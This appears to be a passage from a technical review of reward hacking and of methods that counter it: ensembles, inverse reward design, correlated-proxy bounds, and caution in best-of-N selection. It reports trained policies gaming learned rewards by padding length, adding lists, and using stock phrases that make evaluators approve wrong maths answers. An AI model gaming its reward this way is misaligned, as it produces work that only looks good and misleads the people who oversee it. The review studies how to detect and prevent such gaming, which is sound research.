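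The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also compared answers using PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that was not trained on that data. These comparisons again favoured the ensembles over single models, but they revealed more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the larger reward model had evidently missed some of it.

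### Hacks that the ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers differed sharply from the preference data. They used pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter models, again with the mean. The changes included:

| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers in list format rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
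| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | A measure of copying from the post doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| Factual summaries | Fewer numbers and shorter text | No preference data |

The factual summarisation task was poorly defined because it rewarded only factual accuracy, which favours summaries that make fewer specific claims and so have fewer chances to be wrong. Every ensemble member gave higher rewards to such summaries, and ensembles improved results on this task only slightly.

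In the Reddit data, labellers had a mild preference for longer summaries, and optimisation turned it into a strong one. Lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones, so the preference for lists must have come from how the reward models generalised. One possible reason is similar pretraining, since the five pretraining runs used different samples of the same collection of text.

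The ensemble members also agreed less about lists than about length. The share of lists rose to about 50% in policies trained on three of the five members and in the policy trained on the ensemble. The other two members might have limited this increase under a worst-case score, but the reported analysis covers only the mean.

Ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but they tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimisation pushes the policy. Suppose preferred summaries in the data are slightly longer, and five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. For a summary 30 words longer than any in the data, they add between 2.4 and 3.6 points. If such a summary is really 1 point worse, even the lowest score is 3.4 points too high. The models disagree more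 than they did near the data, but the average bonus has grown in the same proportion. A pessimistic score would have to deduct more than six standard deviations to cancel that bonus.

### Why the simulated study was more favourable

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimism practically eliminated reward hacking in best-of-n selection, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles did not eliminate it. The makeup of the ensembles can't explain this disagreement, since Coste and colleagues used the less diverse kind.

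The labels are a more likely explanation. Flipping a quarter of them at random leaves the gold model's choice as the more probable label for every pair of answers. With enough comparisons and a large enough network, a reward model could still recover the gold model's ranking. The simulated labels therefore contain noise but no misspecification, and the errors that remain come from limited data, random seeds and small networks. (Small networks may share some errors that they are too simple to avoid.)

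Coste and colleagues chose 25% label noise because human labellers often disagree that much, but people's errors may not be random. If 60% of labellers prefer the longer of two summaries when the shorter one is better, collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong choice.

Evaluating with a simulated gold reward also misses the gold model's own faults. The gold model in this experiment was trained on human preferences. If it overrates long answers, a policy that writes increasingly long answers appears to improve. The experiment measures how well a small ensemble can replace a large reward model, but not how far the large model's rewards differ from what people want.

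The two studies also applied different amounts of optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to rough convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues tracked the reward and the KL divergence during training. At a given divergence, a policy that is still learning may not yet exploit the reward model's errors that a converged policy would.

### Evaluators that approve of wrong answers

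Experiments on mathematics problems don't need a gold model, because a program can check the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The training reward did not use the correct answers. An evaluator received the problem, the model's solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

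When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a reward based on the correct answers. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The evaluators came from different developers, so they had much less in common than models that differ only in their random seed. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model had found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

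Averaging logarithms is already somewhat pessimistic. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.745, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.31. The experiment did not test using the lowest of the four scores, which could have helped if one evaluator had continued to reject the stock phrases. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so its judgments could change during training.

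A small amount of outside information worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had 1%. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so little was enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which adds 0.04 to the reward. If the evaluator has the correct answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001 for a wrong one, the reward is −9.2. Even if this happens on only one problem in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by 0.09, which is more than the phrase adds on the others.

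### More diverse reward models

The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest choosing ensemble members that differ as early as possible in training. Hossain and colleagues provide some support for this from language models that judge answers. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the judge trained with the second seed to a group increased the group's effective size by only 0.11 judges.

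It is less clear which differences between models matter most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Among the strongest models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation across developers (0.42) as within one (0.40). The correlation between a strong model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Combining strong and weak judges therefore adds diversity, but the weak ones also make more mistakes.

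*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tries to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single model. It copies parts of a network into eight "experts", trains them together on preferences, and averages their weights to form one reward model. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, policies trained on most versions of the merged model generally got higher gold scores than policies trained on the mean, worst-case or variance-penalised score of four separate reward models. The gold scores still peaked and then fell. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so the comparison can't reveal errors that come from the labels.

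Disagreement can also serve as a filter. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, using language models that graded each answer against a list of criteria. The results on a separate medical benchmark were:

| Source of the reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Average of the two | 0.307 |
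| Average, without the answers they disagreed on most | 0.347 |

Averaging the judges' scores gave a worse result than using the better judge alone, but removing the roughly 5% of answers with the most disagreement improved on it. The method gives those answers the average reward of their group, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages them, whereas a pessimistic score would discourage them. A version that also gave more weight to confident judges reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was one of its two judges and also graded the benchmark. On science questions with known answers, the advantage over the best single judge was much smaller (0.412 compared with 0.406).

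The filter can't remove a bias that all the judges share. When each of four judges was used alone, the model's average answer grew from 1,610 characters before training to between 3,016 and 4,742 after it. With one of these judges, 97% of the answers reached the 4,000-character limit that the researchers used for this measurement. The researchers could correct this bias directly because they already knew about it. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the benchmark score from 0.296 to 0.314.

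## Methods that are pessimistic about the objective itself

A length penalty corrects a reward only if designers already know that the reward favours length, and they usually don't know in advance which fault an agent will exploit. Pessimism can help in that case only if it accounts for uncertainty about the reward itself. A method can consider several rewards that might be the true one, or it can be pessimistic about behaviour for which there is no reason to trust the training reward.

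### A good policy, a mediocre policy and a hack

Suppose an agent chooses among three policies, and two proxy rewards score them as follows:

| Policy | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Mediocre | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hack | 0 | 15 | −2 | −2 |

An agent trained on proxy A picks the hack. Training ten critics on proxy A doesn't help, because with enough data they all estimate the hack's value at about 15. An agent trained on the minimum of the two proxies picks the good policy.

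If proxy B gives the hack 12 instead of −2, the hack's lower score is 12 and the agent picks it. Adding more proxies would not help if they all scored the hack above 8. The protection depends on at least one proxy being roughly right about the exploited behaviour, as does the success of worst-case scoring with learned reward models. Taking the minimum can also be too cautious. If proxy B underrates the good policy at 4, the agent picks the mediocre one.

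The other approach needs only proxy A and a trusted reference policy. The agent deducts λ times each policy's distance from the reference. Let the mediocre policy be the reference, with the good policy at distance 1 and the hack at distance d. The good policy wins if

8 − λ > 5 and 8 − λ > 15 − λd

The first condition requires λ < 3, and the second requires λ(d − 1) > 7. Both can hold only if d is greater than about 3.3, so the hack has to be much further from the reference than the good policy is.

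### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes a way to get alternatives like proxy B from a single written reward. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and makes sure it leads to good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, but provides little evidence about what they want in others.

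In their method, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average features that an agent trained on w̃ collects in the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that a designer with true weights w is more likely to write w̃ if the resulting behaviour scores well under w. Bayes' rule then gives

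P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer's environment has dirt, grass and a target, but no lava. No policy can step on lava there, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the written reward provides no information about the lava weight, however skilled the designer is.

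The agent samples weights from this distribution and picks the path that does best under the worst sample. Some samples give lava a very low reward, so the agent goes around it. An agent that maximised expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it would plan with the average weights.

Worst-case planning depends on some details:

- Taking the worst weights separately at each step worked better than taking them once for the whole path. For a whole path, a single sample has to be pessimistic about every dangerous terrain at once.
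- The rewards need a common zero point, as the scores in an ensemble of reward models do. Of the three options tested, setting the average features from the designer's environment to zero worked best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and whose test maps also had 5% lava. They measured how often the agent stepped on lava. In one version, two sensors always indicated the same terrain during training, but during testing one sensor's reading for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass. In the hardest versions, no feature identified lava, and the agent saw only 50 raw numbers per cell.

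Inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and mostly avoided it when the designer fitted a reward to the raw numbers. It did much worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which had only the three safe categories and sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The method can fail if the prior excludes the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values, where the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, pure yellow is red plus green, so any weighted sum of the colour values gives the target the reward for lava plus the reward for grass. If the true reward makes the target good and both grass and lava bad, no weighted sum can match it, and the worst case over these sums is no guide to it.

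The method can also fail if the designer's environment already contains the hack. In the boat race, φ̃ could describe a boat that steps back and forth over one arrow, and the method would treat this as evidence of what the designer wants. Its model of the designer also leaves out systematic mistakes. Even when the method works, it avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, so the researchers suggest using its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

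A critic ensemble has neither a prior over true rewards nor a description of the environment the designer wrote the reward for. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the method requires knowledge of which other rewards the designer could have chosen and how the agent would behave under a given reward.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the prior with a single number, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But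 human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so this correlation provides almost no information about how the two rewards compare for a car that does.

They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrower than one that counts every policy change that raises the training return and lowers the true return.

Let κ be the correlation, and rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Let g be a policy's gain over the base policy in average proxy reward per step, and G its gain in average true reward. For any policy that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits,

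G ≥ (g − √(1 − κ²) √χ²) / κ

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure d^π has moved from that of the base policy, d⁰:

χ² = Σ d^π(s, a)² / d⁰(s, a) − 1

The proof subtracts κ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has variance 1 − κ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − κ²) √χ². Any further gain in the average proxy reward must come from the true reward.

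With κ = 0.8, a policy with g = 1 and χ² = 1 gains at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations of true reward. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss.

The bound leads to Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ². The base policy has a bound of zero, so a policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the base policy, though it may be no better. For every κ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero.

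Language model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities instead. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up. For example, in a diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the base policy's actions but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty also grows faster than the KL divergence. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, it contributes 999 to the average that defines χ², but only 6.9 to the KL divergence.

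These are the median true returns over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
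| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

(For the language model, each answer is a single action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same.)

Every policy trained without a penalty hacked its proxy, whereas every policy trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy beat the base policy. Training with this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The true reward for the language model was a larger reward model, which the researchers didn't train on because they found that policies hacked it too when optimised enough.

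The table uses the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true return, but the χ² penalty on occupancy also worked well over a fairly wide range of weights.

This method relies on outside information that critics trained on the proxy do not provide, namely a base policy worth staying close to and an estimate of how well the proxy tracks the true reward under that policy.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

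Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation κ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent for the worst of them. In terms of the three-policy example, they use every possible proxy B that fits the correlation. The worst case has a formula:

G ≥ κg − √(1 − κ²) √(χ² − g²)

For the policy with κ = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.24, almost the same as before. Some reward in the set meets the bound exactly, so no stronger guarantee is possible under the same assumptions.

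The correlation sets no limit on how bad the reward could be at state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, and ORPO's policies visited some of these pairs. ORPO and the worst-case method both use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits a pair than the reference does, and Liu and colleagues found that ORPO trained this network too little. In the traffic task, longer training cut the share of ORPO's visits that went to these pairs from 0.038% to 0.018%, while the worst-case method had no such visits.

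A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, which excludes many implausible rewards. These are the true returns, with glucose in thousands:

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
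| Worst case | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, known features | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |
| Reward model ensemble | – | – | – | 16.12 | – |

The worst-case method beat the reference policy in all five tasks. ORPO fell below the reference policy in the pandemic task but earned more true reward than the worst-case method in three of the five. In the language model task, the ensemble had the highest proxy score of the three methods and the lowest true score. This is only one comparison, but it's what one would expect if the ensemble's members shared errors.

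The worst-case method's clearest advantage was in worst-case return, which was −268 in the traffic task compared with −19,600 for ORPO. This gap is less impressive because the method trains on worst-case return. Returns are also measured in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, so −19,600 corresponds to a reward that hardly any designer would intend.

The theorem doesn't explain the gains in true return either. The reference policy's worst-case return is zero by definition, and the worst-case method's policies all had negative worst-case returns, so the bound did not guarantee that any of them would beat the reference. The version with known features had positive guarantees of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, but these covered only rewards made from the proxy's features. The true rewards also depended on commute time in the traffic task and political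 cost in the pandemic task. With the true rewards' features, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

Results also depended heavily on the assumed κ. Liu and colleagues trained the worst-case method with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In the traffic task, seven of the nine gave a lower true return than the reference policy. In tomato watering, κ = 0.4 gave 8.24 and κ = 0.7 gave 0.16. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low κ to excessive caution. But a fully cautious agent could have kept to the reference policy, so inaccurate estimates or poor optimisation probably contributed.

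They chose κ by the worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward, and the policies trained with the chosen values all beat the reference policy. The rule is still hard to justify, because each κ defines a different set of rewards and so a different worst case. They also suggest a better-founded option, which is to obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, estimate the correlation, and use the lower end of its confidence interval. This again requires information about the true reward that adding more critics cannot provide.

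*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also treats training on a learned reward as a decision under a misspecified objective, but it uses regret instead of value. A policy's regret under a proxy is how far it scores below the best policy for that proxy. In the three-policy example, the largest regret is 7 for the good policy, 10 for the mediocre one and 11 for the hack, so minimising the largest regret also picks the good policy. If proxy B gives the hack 12, the hack has no regret under either proxy and is picked again.

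### When no penalty weight works

A penalty for leaving a reference policy can work only if, at some penalty weight λ, the desired policy scores higher than both the reference and the policy that hacks the reward. Opryshko and colleagues checked this in the four gridworlds on which they had tested their filter. For each random seed, they used three agents: a safe agent trained only without the loophole, which served as the reference; an agent that hacked the training reward; and an Oracle trained on the true reward. They then calculated whether there was a positive λ at which the Oracle would score higher than the other two.

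The agents' value estimates had to be turned into policies with some randomness. One way was a softmax, which gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value. The other, ε-greedy, picks the best action except for a random one 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of the ten seeds for which a suitable weight existed:

| Policy and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
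|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no seed had a suitable weight. Where one existed, it could differ between seeds, so a single weight might not have worked for all of them. Finding the right weight would be harder in practice than in this test, because it would require knowing which agent was the Oracle.

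These results show that the penalty can rule out the best policy, but not that it never helps, so they need not conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' success in tomato watering. Opryshko and colleagues compared three fixed policies, whereas ORPO can train a policy that lies between the reference and the Oracle. Such a policy could improve on the reference without hacking, even if the penalty ranks the Oracle below the hack. The two experiments also used different reference policies.

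### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism after training, when best-of-N selection picks among a language model's answers. Its method, caution, lowers the scores of answers unlike the model's usual ones.

It works as follows:

1. The language model writes answers to a set of training problems. No one has to label them.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those answers.
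3. For each new candidate answer, the method measures the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

The predictor tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so those answers lose more reward. Curiosity, a related technique, uses the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage agents to explore.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a language model of 3 billion parameters. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The true reward was whether the answer was correct. Each cell gives the highest accuracy for any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

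| Score used to select answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline at large N, and the combined score did best. On the other two sets, familiarity alone did better than the combined score, so adding the reward model's score made the results worse.

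Two examples suggest that caution may have helped partly by favouring answers in the usual format. For one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required format first among 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. For another, caution raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Favouring the usual format could matter less in tasks that don't have one.

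The choice of features and predictor also mattered. When the predictor learned the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 was at best 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. A larger predictor had about half the error of a small one on its training task, but accuracy was 80.2% with the larger predictor and 82.2% with the small one, because the larger one also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers well.

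Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, and that its advantage grows at least in proportion to √(log N). The proof relies on strong assumptions about the true reward, the reward model and the predictor.

The outside information here is a sample of ordinary answers and the assumption that the reward model is reliable on them. The approach depends mostly on that assumption. If the language model often writes confident wrong answers and the reward model overrates them, the predictor learns their features too, and caution hardly lowers their scores. Offline agents that stay inside their data have the same weakness when the data contain the hack. A correct answer can also lose reward just because it uses an unusual method.
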